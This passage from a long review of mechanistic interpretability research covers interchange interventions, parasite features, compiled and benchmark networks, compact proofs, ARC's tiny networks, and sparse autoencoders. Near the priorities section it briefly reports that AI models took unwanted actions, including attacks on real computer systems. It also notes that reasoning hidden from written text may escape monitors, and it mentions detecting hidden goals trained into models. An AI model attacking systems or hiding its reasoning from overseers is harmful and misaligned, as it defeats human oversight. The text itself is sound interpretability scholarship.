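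They found something similar in GPT-2 Small. The MLP in layer 8 plays no notable part in the name circuit, yet distributed alignment search found a direction among its neurons that shifts the model's preference between names. At least three quarters of the dimensions in the space of neuron activations have no effect on the MLP's output, so there are many disconnected directions. In the table, a fall of 100% means the model no longer prefers either name on average.

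| What the experimenter swaps | Fall in the logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons of MLP 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in MLP 8 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in that stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that name movers' queries ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

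The MLP direction depends heavily on its disconnected part, while the residual stream direction hardly does. Makelov and colleagues even found an MLP direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and regard these results as facts about distributed representations. They applied the same check to h₃, the direction that carries the signal in the toy network. After they removed its disconnected part, the swap from 1 to 5 moved the output only to 1.8, so the check would reject a direction that everyone considers good. If what remains of h₃ is rescaled to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues did in their experiments, the swap gives 5 again, but the supposedly illusory direction then also gives 5. So the check can't separate good directions from bad ones in this toy network, with or without rescaling.

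Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial there, because rotating the hidden layer would make the suspect direction the one that carries the signal. In GPT-2, a rotation with that effect would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model.

Wu and colleagues also consider an accuracy of 4% a clear failure to find anything. They note that a logit difference can mislead, because it would halve if the right answer's probability fell from 50.5% to 50.25%, even though no answer would change. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually share a signal and that three components that each shift the preference by half would together reliably flip it.

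Their second example is weaker. They used a single pair of facts to train a direction in GPT-2 XL to change the completion of "The Eiffel Tower is in" from "Paris" to "Rome". Wu and colleagues object that this tests only the algorithm "return the source's answer", on the same pair used to fit the direction. The objection seems right to me for this experiment, but it doesn't apply to the name task, where the test sentences used new names and templates.

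The two sides disagree less in practice than the dispute suggests, because neither thinks that MLP 8 stores the position of the repeated name. Swapping all of the MLP's neurons has no useful effect, and this simple check would have given reason for suspicion without any analysis of disconnected directions.

### Maps that can match any algorithm

Distributed alignment search uses rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map between activations and variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that if the map is unrestricted, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. These include that different inputs produce different hidden states and that the rest of the network can produce every possible output.

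Roughly, a flexible enough map can recover the input from the hidden state, compute the variable's value and store it in a separate coordinate. Its inverse can then produce a hidden state from which the network will give the required answer. In that case, the map does the computation that the experimenter attributes to the network.

This also happens in practice. With non-linear maps, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% interchange accuracy on the name task in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. They also aligned the algorithm with the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do it either. An algorithm can therefore fit a network that can't perform the task, which is a further problem beyond Méloux and colleagues' finding that several algorithms can fit one network.

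Allowing only linear maps blocks the proof, but it assumes that networks store their variables linearly. Geiger and colleagues don't want to build this assumption into the theory, and they cite simple recurrent networks whose "onion" representations a linear map cannot separate into their parts. Sutter and colleagues see a dilemma because linear maps may miss real variables, but there is no principled limit on how powerful the maps should be once nonlinear ones are allowed.

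One of their results suggests a partial solution. As a Pythia model trained, simpler maps became enough for a perfect score, so the map's complexity provides information about the network even when the score alone does not. An experimenter could fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network and count only the improvement over that baseline.

### Parasite features

Linear maps are not safe either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes swaps that combine a direction that only detects a property of the input with a direction that only steers the output. The paper begins with a deliberately absurd algorithm for English that uses a singular verb if the subject is masculine and a plural verb if it is feminine. The algorithm predicts "The man next to the counter is" and "The woman next to the counter are".

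Imagine a model that handles English correctly, with a hidden state of two numbers. The first is −2 for a masculine subject and 2 for a feminine one, and nothing later in the model reads it. The second controls the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive values giving "are". Both subjects are singular, so "man" has the state (−2, −1) and "woman" has (2, −1). An experimenter now swaps along the direction halfway between the two axes, which adds or subtracts 2 from both numbers:

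| Base | Source | State before | State after | Verb after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | woman | (−2, −1) | (0, 1) | are |
| woman | man | (2, −1) | (0, −3) | is |

Both results match the absurd algorithm, although gender never affects the verb in this model. Swapping either number alone would have no effect, because the rest of the model doesn't use the first and the second is the same in both sentences. Swapping along the combined direction, however, turns a difference in gender into a change of verb.

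Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs by the property, another steers the output, and the separation is large enough relative to the spread within each group. Under stricter conditions, a suitable rotation also exists. In Pythia-1B they found a map that let a subject's gender control the verb's number. Rotations alone had some effect, but the strong results came from a slightly more flexible map, which rotates the state and then applies an arbitrary reversible linear map to two of its coordinates.

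Any linguist would see the problem with this example, and an ordinary accuracy test reveals it because the unaltered model doesn't write "the woman are". Addition is a more troubling case because Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of two-digit sums right and plausibly computes whether to carry a one. If the base is 27 + 64 and the source is 18 + 11, which needs no carry, swapping the carry should change the answer from 91 to 81. Unlike rotations, the more flexible map could produce this effect reliably.

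Three further results suggest that the map had not found the model's carry variable:

- Ablating the two dimensions it used lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Ablating random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%.
- The states of ordinary sums all lay in a region where the model's answer stayed the same. The direction that separated sums with and without a carry was perpendicular to the one that changed the answer. In a comparison case, real agreement between subject and verb, the states already lay in the regions that produced their own answers.
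- The researchers could use the same carry-detecting direction to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which no carry would do.

The ablation is the least decisive of these, because other parts of the model might have compensated. The results also don't show that Llama has no carry variable, since it could store one non-linearly.

Makelov and colleagues' silent directions are a special case of parasite features. Wu and colleagues defended the use of directions that later parts of the network ignore, but their reply is less convincing for parasite features in general. A parasite feature needs no such direction, because the model may use the detecting direction for something else, such as choosing between "he" and "she". The steering direction may also be active on ordinary inputs, so the altered state can look quite normal. This makes a parasite harder to catch than the unusual states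 that *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) warns about. The argument's weak point is the idea that two directions are "causally unrelated". Sutter and colleagues give conditions that should be sufficient for this, but no general definition, so researchers could still disagree about whether a feature is parasitic in less obvious cases.

### What passing and failing establish

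A failed swap doesn't show that a variable is absent. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives two reasons. One is redundancy, as with the name movers and their backups. The other is that causal dependence isn't always transitive. For example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and therefore survives, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, one part of a network can affect a second, and the second can affect the output, yet swapping the first part's state leaves the output unchanged.

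Measuring a swap's effect on an internal variable instead of the answer can therefore help. Mueller did this, with ablation-style interventions, for a feature in Pythia-70M that promotes the next number in a list. In an earlier circuit for the whole task, this feature had no inputs, because the search kept only parts that affected the final answer. When he made the feature the target, he found a chain of features leading to it, starting with features for single numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences.

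Passing a swap test shows that, on inputs like those tested, an experimenter can control the network's answer by intervening at that place, as if setting the algorithm's variable. That is enough to steer the model, but it doesn't show that the network uses the variable there when nobody intervenes. If the map between internal states and the algorithm's variables is flexible enough, passing the test shows almost nothing about the network.

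The stronger claim has the additional support it needs for the position of the repeated name in GPT-2 Small. The learned direction in the residual stream separates the two orders of names on ordinary sentences, and the S-inhibition heads write to it. Its cosine similarity with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. However, at least a quarter of the swaps failed to flip the answer, and it is still unclear exactly what "position" means.

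## Stricter tests on constructed and very small networks

It is still unclear what "position" means in GPT-2 Small, partly because the variable arose in training and researchers have to infer its meaning from experiments. If they instead build a network to follow a chosen algorithm, they know its variables in advance. Provided that the construction worked, a method's result is wrong if it conflicts with that algorithm, whereas a result that conflicts with a published circuit may be right.

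### Compiling a program into weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, describe a compiler that turns programs written in RASP into the weights of a transformer. One of their examples computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

For the text x a c x, the results are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

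The compiler first builds a graph of the program's operations and lists every value each variable can take. It then translates each operation separately into the corresponding attention head or MLP. Next, it places these blocks in layers, each after the blocks it depends on, and gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream. Finally, it produces the weight matrices.

The residual stream of the example network has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one holds `is_x` and one holds `frac_prevs`. The first MLP writes `is_x`, the second attention layer averages it, and the other two layers do nothing. Anyone who knows what each dimension holds can follow the whole computation by reading the stream.

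Compiled transformers are much tidier than trained ones. They have no superposition or layer normalisation, their heads either select a position or ignore it, and they can't slightly raise or lower a token's probability as the heads in the name circuit do. A method might succeed on them just by treating single dimensions as variables. Lindner and colleagues therefore regard such tests as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". Failing them isn't conclusive either, because a method may depend on properties that only trained networks have.

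Lindner and colleagues also tried to make the compiled networks more realistic. They compressed the residual stream into fewer dimensions with a learned matrix, kept all other weights fixed, and trained the matrix to reproduce both the final output and the output of every layer. The example network worked about as well with six dimensions as with 14. A network that sorts numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but the cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original ones averaged only about 0.8. It seemed to store each token's target position as a single number, whereas the compiled network used a separate dimension for each possible position. Even this restricted training changed how the network represented a variable, so the compiler's labels were no longer exactly right.

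### Training a network to hold a known circuit

For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained new networks to follow known circuits. The benchmark has 86 models, 85 based on compiled RASP programs and one on a simplified version of the name circuit. They used interchange interventions for training instead of testing. They assigned each part of a circuit to a head or MLP in the new network, swapped that part's activation between two inputs, and penalised the network if its output differed from the circuit's output after the same swap.

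An earlier version of the technique used only this penalty and the ordinary training loss, so nodes outside the circuit could still affect the output. As an invented example, suppose a network should compute 3x + 2 and its circuit uses only node A. A holds 3x, B holds x, C holds −x, and the output is their sum plus 2. For x = 1 the output is 5, which is correct. Replacing A with its value for x = 4 gives 14, which also matches the algorithm. But replacing B in the same way gives 8, although B should have no effect.

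Gupta and colleagues added a second penalty that applied when swapping a part outside the circuit changed the output. They trained each model until it passed every swap of both kinds on held-out inputs. In the 16 models they examined, parts outside the circuit had little effect on the output, whereas some had large effects under the earlier technique.

Zero ablation of parts outside the circuit did change the output. The circuit may still be complete, because the second penalty allows such parts to contribute a constant, which zero ablation removes. But Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the result could also mean the circuits are not entirely right.

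The models look more natural than compiled ones. In the example shown, the weights are distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained network, and ACDC's results on the benchmark models correlate better with its results on ordinary networks than its results on compiled models do. ACDC clearly outperformed subnetwork probing, a method that learns which parts to mask, although the difference between the two had been less clear on circuits found by hand. Edge attribution patching, which estimates effects from gradients, did poorly, but a version with integrated gradients did about as well as ACDC.

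That ranking may partly reflect how the models were made. Their gradients were unusually small, possibly because training continued until every swap succeeded, and small gradients would handicap some gradient-based methods. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on these models will not give faithful results on large ones. The small gradients are a reason to doubt this, since a method could fail here because of a problem that doesn't arise in ordinary networks.

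Success may not carry over to language models either, because each benchmark model contains one small circuit, while a language model performs a huge number of tasks with the same parts. The benchmark's name circuit has three steps, each with a layer to itself. It lacks the backup and negative heads that caused much of the difficulty in GPT-2 Small.

Constructed networks are perhaps most useful for calibrating a method before applying it elsewhere. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) presents a way to test whether two networks follow the same algorithm without describing that algorithm. The method creates variants of each network that should share its algorithm, then checks whether a network's internal states are more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. A score of 1 means the comparison can't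 distinguish the two networks, and 0 means it always can.

To calibrate the test, the researchers wrote six RASP programs that check whether ten numbers are a reordering of 1 to 10, and made 100 networks from each with Gupta and colleagues' technique. Four programs sort the numbers and two count them. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. On the name task, the average score was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies that found one circuit in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models. For these pre-trained models, though, the answer used to judge the test again comes from published circuits, at least one of which contains a doubtful label.

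### Judging an explanation by the proof it permits

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) judge explanations of trained networks without a reference circuit. Running a small network on every possible input proves how accurate it is, but a good explanation should permit a shorter proof by showing which inputs can be handled together. They score an explanation by the length of the proof and by how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the true accuracy.

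Researchers trained 151 transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The head does this by attending more to larger numbers and copying what it attends to. Attention grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by one, so 50 gets roughly 12 times as much attention as 48.

Each proof combines a program that calculates a number from the network's weights with an argument that this number can't exceed the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The number of arithmetic operations in the program measures the proof's length.

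| Proof | Main idea | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Run all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | Treat the network as a sum of separate paths | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also use the details of the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force. It relies on a property of one-layer attention-only transformers. For example, the network must be right on the input 50, 12, 7, 31 if it is right on every input that has 50 as its largest number, ends in 31, and fills the other places with 50, 31 and at most one of 12 and 7. The number of cases therefore grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fourth power. The sub-cubic proof groups numbers well below the largest and assumes the worst case in each group, which reduces the number of operations by another factor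 of 16.

A proof has to assume the worst case for every part of the network that the explanation doesn't cover. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that sets every unexplained part to its most harmful value. This ablation is much harsher than mean ablation, but the proof's guarantee covers every input and doesn't depend on a choice of replacement values.

More faithful explanations gave better guarantees. The sub-cubic proofs treat the attention scores as depending on a single direction, the size of the number. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was tighter for networks where this approximation was more accurate. The clearest trend explained 41% of the variance, so other factors also affected the bounds.

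The main obstacle is the accumulation of small errors. Suppose a network makes 100 independent errors of size 0.1, each equally likely to be positive or negative. Their sum is typically about 1, but a proof without information about their signs must allow for 10. Gross and colleagues had this problem when they simplified the three matrices that determine the attention scores. Simplifying the product of the three caused only a small error. But simplifying each matrix separately and assuming that the errors combined in the worst way gave an error bound orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up.

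A loose bound is therefore weak evidence against an explanation. The sub-cubic proofs guarantee only 70% accuracy for networks that are right 99.9% of the time, although the account of what the head does seems essentially correct. Most of the gap probably comes from unexplained remainders that would take a lot of computation to bound.

Compact proofs are better suited to comparing explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) turns rival explanations of the same networks into proofs and finds that its own explanation gives tighter bounds from shorter proofs. The explanations don't need to share any units to be compared this way, which makes the method attractive for choosing between abstractions. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) applies the approach to a known gap in the account of modular addition, namely how the MLP works. It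 explains the MLP as a form of numerical integration, in which a sum of many terms approximates an integral, and backs this with a formal proof.

Nobody has produced such a proof for a language model. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how to build one in principle from a crosscoder, a feature dictionary that covers several layers. In that outline, error arises whenever several features affect the same MLP neuron, so such interactions weaken the guarantee.

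### Estimating accuracy without sampling

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behavior. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded their project, takes this approach to some even smaller networks. ARC released them in January 2026 as *AlgZoo*, a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks.

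ARC treats an explanation of a network as an estimate of the network's accuracy (strictly, its loss) deduced from the weights, without running the network on sample inputs. ARC compares the error of these estimates with that of random sampling given the same amount of computation, and uses a measure called surprise accounting to decide whether it fully understands a network.

Surprise accounting counts, in bits, the unexpected facts an explanation relies on. A check with two equally likely outcomes adds one bit, and a coincidence with a probability of 1 in 2,048 adds 11. The total also includes any surprise about the network's accuracy that remains after the explanation. ARC then compares the total with the amount of selection that training did. If only one in 2⁴⁰ sets of weights would perform as well as the trained ones, training did about 40 bits of selection. An explanation that needs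 far more bits than this probably treats several facts with a common cause as separate coincidences.

### The network with ten parameters

ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. Such a network reads one number x at a time and updates a hidden state h:

h_new = ReLU(W h + w x)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. After the last number, an output matrix turns the hidden state into one logit for each position.

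The smallest network in ARC's case study has two hidden neurons, reads two numbers, and has to find the smaller one. ARC also gives a version with hand-picked weights that does this perfectly. Its neurons receive x with weights +1 and −1. Each has a weight of −1 on its own previous value and +1 on the other's. The logit for the first position is the first neuron's value minus the second's, and the logit for the second position is the reverse.

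Suppose the numbers are 2 and 5. After reading 2, the neurons are (2, 0). The recurrent weights turn this into (−2, 2), the new number adds (5, −5), and ReLU turns the total of (3, −3) into (3, 0). The logits are 3 and −3, so the network correctly chooses the first position. In general, the neurons end up holding the positive parts of x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁.

The trained network works in almost the same way, but its weights are less neat. The second logit minus the first is always

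a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive and depend on which neurons are active. This divides the plane of possible inputs into six wedges. In four of them only one neuron is active at the end, and the signs and rough sizes of the weights guarantee the right answer. The other two wedges contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the right answer changes. Both neurons are active there, and the network is accurate only because a₀ and a₁ are nearly equal, to about 1 part in 2,048.

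That near-equality also gives the error rate. The network makes mistakes only in the slivers between the line x₀ = x₁ and its own boundary, which together take up about 1/(2π × 2,048) of a full turn. ARC draws the inputs from a normal distribution, which spreads them evenly over all directions, so the network should be wrong about once in 13,000 cases, very close to the measured rate. Random sampling would need tens of thousands of examples to estimate the accuracy as precisely.

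ARC counts the surprise as follows:

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of the ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four recurrent weights is larger or smaller than 1 | 4 |
| Whether a₀ or a₁ is larger in each of the four safe wedges | 4 |
| Near-equality of a₀ and a₁ in the two remaining wedges | 22 |
| Surprise left over | about 0 |
| Total | about 40 |

The third row looks redundant because, in each safe wedge, the ratio of a₀ to a₁ is the size of one of the recurrent weights, which the second row already compares with 1. Without that row, the count would be about 36 bits.

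Either total supports ARC's conclusion that it fully understands this network, since training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal. But nobody has measured how many bits of selection training supplied. ARC says only that 40 is a plausible match, so its conclusion is less exact than the table suggests.

### Why 432 parameters are too many

The next network in the case study has four hidden neurons and 32 parameters, reads three numbers, and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking every region of inputs would no longer be an adequate explanation, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list and each one adds surprise. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to treat many regions together. The resulting estimates were roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC believes it more or less fully understands the network, though it is less sure than with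 the smaller one.

A network with 16 hidden neurons reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. It has 432 parameters. Here ARC looked for meaningful features, as researchers do in larger models, and found some. Neurons 2 and 4 track the largest number so far. At each step, neuron 2 takes the sum of their previous values, and neuron 4 takes the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum:

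| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Neurons 1, 6 and 7 build on this pair. Neurons 1 and 6, for example, compute the largest number so far with one particular position left out, minus the latest number. These features are useful because leaving out the largest number makes the second-largest the new maximum. ARC used this idea to design by hand a network that is 99% accurate.

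The analysis stalls here. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC has not matched most of the trained neurons to those in its hand-designed network. Its descriptions of the five neurons are also approximate, and the errors grow as the neurons become more complex, much as they do in compact proofs. ARC considers the account incomplete because it doesn't yield a good estimate of the network's accuracy, though it would be a respectable partial account by the usual standards of circuit research.

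ARC has publicly challenged others to produce an estimate that matches random sampling on this network, which it would consider a major breakthrough. Readers have since described more of the network's structure, but none seems to have produced such an estimate. In an August talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still called such models "remarkably challenging to fully interpret" and proposed matching sampling as an intermediate target.

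ARC argues that language models can easily perform these tasks, so fully understanding the small networks is practically a precondition for fully understanding a language model. This seems too strong, because part of the difficulty may come from the trained network having so few neurons: it has 16, while ARC's hand-designed network uses 22. A larger model might do the same task in a way that is easier to describe, although there would be far more to explain in the model as a whole.

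ARC wants an algorithm that produces good estimates for any network. It doesn't require an explanation that people can read, and says that "interpretability" may be the wrong word for its goal. An abstraction could therefore do well on ARC's measures even if its units meant nothing to a human reader.

### Whether to aim for a complete explanation

Two large interpretability teams have moved away from complete explanation as their main goal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the Google DeepMind team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems more directly relevant to safety. Several of these researchers had worked on the research described here, including ACDC, Tracr, and the accounts of modular addition and copy suppression.

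They were disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including their own. Existing techniques also work poorly on the behaviours they now consider most important, which involve large models, complex environments and long chains of reasoning. They recommend measuring progress on concrete tasks, such as discovering a hidden goal trained into a model, and trying simple methods like prompting before inventing new ones.

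*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) defends the original goal of full understanding. Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving a personal view, compares it to using a debugger instead of print statements. Print statements reveal a few facts at a time and can mislead, while a debugger exposes wrong assumptions the programmer didn't know they had made. Gao also expects understanding to carry over better to future systems, because people who know why a safety method works are more likely to foresee when it will stop working.

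Gao sees room for measurable progress because every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures. To show progress on weaker measures, Gao compares the name circuit, which has about two dozen heads of 64 channels each, with recent circuits of about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours of roughly similar complexity. The recent circuits come from models trained to have sparse weights, so the comparison is imperfect. Some newer evidence also suggests that neurons are better units than many researchers assumed. According to *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), the company Goodfire found that pruning the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's loss by only 2.9%.

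A comment on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* questions whether complete explanation is possible, because a large model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. Even a complete answer to one narrow question would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that changes the answer. The commenter had once hoped for strong but imperfect arguments instead, but self-repair and negative heads made them less optimistic. The name circuit supports this worry, since its backup heads were nearly invisible until someone removed the name movers.

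Another objection concerns how researchers choose projects. A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that people can seldom predict how a major discovery will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin could not have. This is a fair point about basic research, but it gives no particular reason to expect a breakthrough here.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. The team had long aimed to explain models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but over the previous year it had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Several of Lindsey's reasons concern urgency. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so reading a model's text may no longer be enough to catch misbehaviour. Anthropic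 also needs to investigate why its models have taken unwanted actions, including attacks on real computer systems.

These decisions are much better evidence of what experienced researchers expect to produce useful results soon than of what is possible. A monitor can be useful if it catches more misbehaviour than the alternatives, even when nobody can explain most of the model. Showing that nothing else in the model could change the result is much harder, and no one has yet done it convincingly for the 432-parameter network.

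## Sparse feature dictionaries tested on known circuits

Sparse dictionaries are the most common tool for breaking a language model into interpretable components. They are meant to undo superposition by listing the features a network represents, without anyone specifying them in advance. Training always produces a list of features, whether or not the model uses them. Known circuits allow a partial check of whether it does.

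### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features. For an activation a, it computes

f = ReLU(W_enc (a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

Each entry of f is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. The vectors b_enc and b_dec are learned constants, and â is the reconstruction. There are usually many more features than a has dimensions. Training minimises

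‖a − â‖² + λ Σ_j f_j

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. The columns of W_dec must have length 1, since otherwise training could avoid the penalty by making the columns very long and the feature strengths tiny.

Suppose an SAE without constants has learned the three directions from the earlier example of superposition in a plane, and uses them for both reading and writing. If only one feature is on, the reconstruction is perfect. If two are on, the SAE identifies the right two but gives each a strength of 0.5, so the reconstruction is half as long as it should be.

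### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE describes what an activation contains but not how an MLP turns one set of features into another. Thousands of neurons may lie between a feature before the MLP and a feature after it, and the first feature's effect on the second depends on which neurons happen to be active. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoid this problem by replacing the MLP. A transcoder reads the MLP's input x and predicts its output:

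z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Training minimises ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ_j z_j. If transcoders replace the MLPs in two layers, the direct contribution of feature i in the earlier layer to feature j in the later one, at the same token, is

z_i(x) × (d_i · e_j)

Here d_i is the direction that feature i writes and e_j is the direction that feature j reads. If feature i has a strength of 3 and the dot product of d_i and e_j is 0.5, feature i adds 1.5 to the input of feature j. A researcher can compute the dot product from the weights, and it stays the same for every input while the strength changes with the text.

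Dunefsky and colleagues tried to identify some features in GPT-2 Small without seeing any text that activated them. For one feature, they traced its connections back to semicolons, surnames and years, and correctly guessed that it responded to semicolons between citations. In three models, transcoders were at least as accurate as SAEs with similar sparsity, although the researchers had tuned the learning rate for transcoders. Their method explains what attention heads carry between positions but takes the attention patterns as given.

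In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the MLP's input at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced this design in 2025, together with the attribution graph, which describes the computation on a single prompt. The graph's nodes are the active features, the input tokens and the output logits, and its edges show how much each node contributes to another. Error nodes represent whatever the transcoder failed to predict. Including them preserves the model's real MLP outputs but leaves part of the graph unexplained.

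### A dictionary built from known variables

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, first worked out what a good dictionary for the name task would look like and then compared SAEs with it. They described each sentence by three variables: the name that is the right answer, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. Their supervised dictionary has one feature for every value of each variable, and approximates an activation as

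a ≈ ā + u(answer) + u(repeated name) + u(order)

The vector ā is the average activation. Each u is the average activation over sentences with that value, minus ā. For example, if ā is (2, 2) and the average over sentences whose answer is "Mary" is (3, 2), the feature for "Mary" as the answer is (1, 0). To change the answer from "Mary" to "Anna", an experimenter subtracts this feature and adds the one for "Anna".

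The researchers built such dictionaries for the queries, keys, values and outputs of all 26 heads in the circuit. They judged each edit by comparing its effect with that of swapping in the activation from a real sentence that differed only in the edited variable. Exchanging a single feature gave the same prediction as the real swap in over 80% of cases. This is stronger evidence than the same score from a learned alignment, because the features are simple averages that were not optimised to change the model's answer, so they are much less likely to be parasite features.

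How well a dictionary approximated the model's behaviour depended on the choice of variables. Makelov and colleagues also tried describing each sentence by its first, second and third names. Those names determine the other three variables, but the resulting dictionary did this poorly.

The supervised dictionary also added a detail to the known circuit. Name mover 10.0 receives the right answer from name movers 9.6 and 9.9, and this lowers its attention to that name. Its attention to the repeated name is also lower, so it distinguishes the two names mainly by their order.

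### Testing the learned dictionaries

Makelov and colleagues trained one set of SAEs on sentences from the name task and another on ordinary web text, then tested both in three ways.

**Sufficiency and necessity.** To test sufficiency, they replaced activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how well the model still did the task. To test necessity, they removed the reconstruction and left in only what the SAE had missed. If the SAE has missed nothing relevant, this should do as much harm as mean ablation. The score is

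necessity = 1 − |L_mean − L_removed| / |L_mean − L_intact|

where L is the average logit difference. With invented values of 3.3 for the intact model, 0.3 after mean ablation and 0.9 after removing the reconstruction, the score is 1 − 0.6/3 = 0.8. The task SAEs did clearly worse than the supervised dictionary, though not disastrously, and the web-text SAEs did worse still.

The sparse control test used pairs of sentences that differed in one variable. For each pair, a search chose a limited number of features to remove from the first sentence's activation or add from the second's, to bring the first activation as close as possible to the second. The search could choose different features for each pair and ignored what they meant, so it did not penalise an SAE for using unfamiliar concepts.

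With up to six changes, the task SAEs could edit the order of the names but could only slightly edit the answer. The results for the repeated name were mostly unclear, because making no edit often gave the right prediction too. The web-text SAEs often needed 32 or more changes to have a noticeable effect, and some of these edits replaced almost the entire reconstruction. As a control, the researchers trained SAEs on the task with their feature directions fixed at random, and these did about as well as the web-text SAEs. Training on the task gave the random SAEs an advantage, but only matching them is still a poor result for the web-text SAEs, whose directions are supposed to be the model's own features.

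**Interpretability.** For each feature, the researchers looked for a simple description of the sentences that activated it, such as "the answer is Mary" or "the repeated name is one of these ten". They scored each description by

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of activating sentences that fit the description, and recall is the share of fitting sentences that activate the feature. Both sets of SAEs had many high-scoring features, and the descriptions agreed with the heads' known roles. In the task SAEs, keeping only features that scored at least 0.6 often preserved much of the model's performance.

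The web-text SAEs therefore had interpretable features but offered little control. A feature can reliably indicate a variable even if changing the feature does not change the variable for the rest of the model. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) reports a related gap in a controlled setting where the true features were known. An SAE could learn a feature's direction but fail to detect when the feature was present. Even in a well-trained SAE, 9% of the features that closely matched a true direction never became active when the true feature was present. In a degraded SAE, the figure was as high as 77%.

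These results probably understate what SAEs can do on the name task. Makelov and colleagues did not tune their SAEs exhaustively, and between 20% and 90% of the features in each web-text SAE were dead, meaning they almost never activated. They studied only one task in one model.

### Occlusion and over-splitting

Makelov and colleagues describe two more specific failures, both in the queries of name mover 10.0. The model uses both the answer and the repeated name, which these queries contain. The task SAEs had a feature for almost every name when it was the answer, but across a wide range of settings they had recognisable features for at most 22 of the 216 names when they were the repeated name. Makelov and colleagues call this occlusion.

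In the supervised dictionary, the features for the answer are slightly longer than those for the repeated name. When the researchers shrank the answer features in the activations, newly trained SAEs learned more features for the repeated name and fewer for the answer. A simplified calculation suggests why a small difference in length could matter. Suppose a feature has length r whenever it is present and doesn't overlap with any other. Leaving it out adds r² to the loss. Including it at the best strength, r − λ/2, reduces the loss by

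(r − λ/2)²

With λ = 1, the saving is 0.25 for a feature of length 1 but only 0.09 for one of length 0.8. This can't be the whole explanation, because some of the SAEs had 8,192 features, enough for both sets of names many times over.

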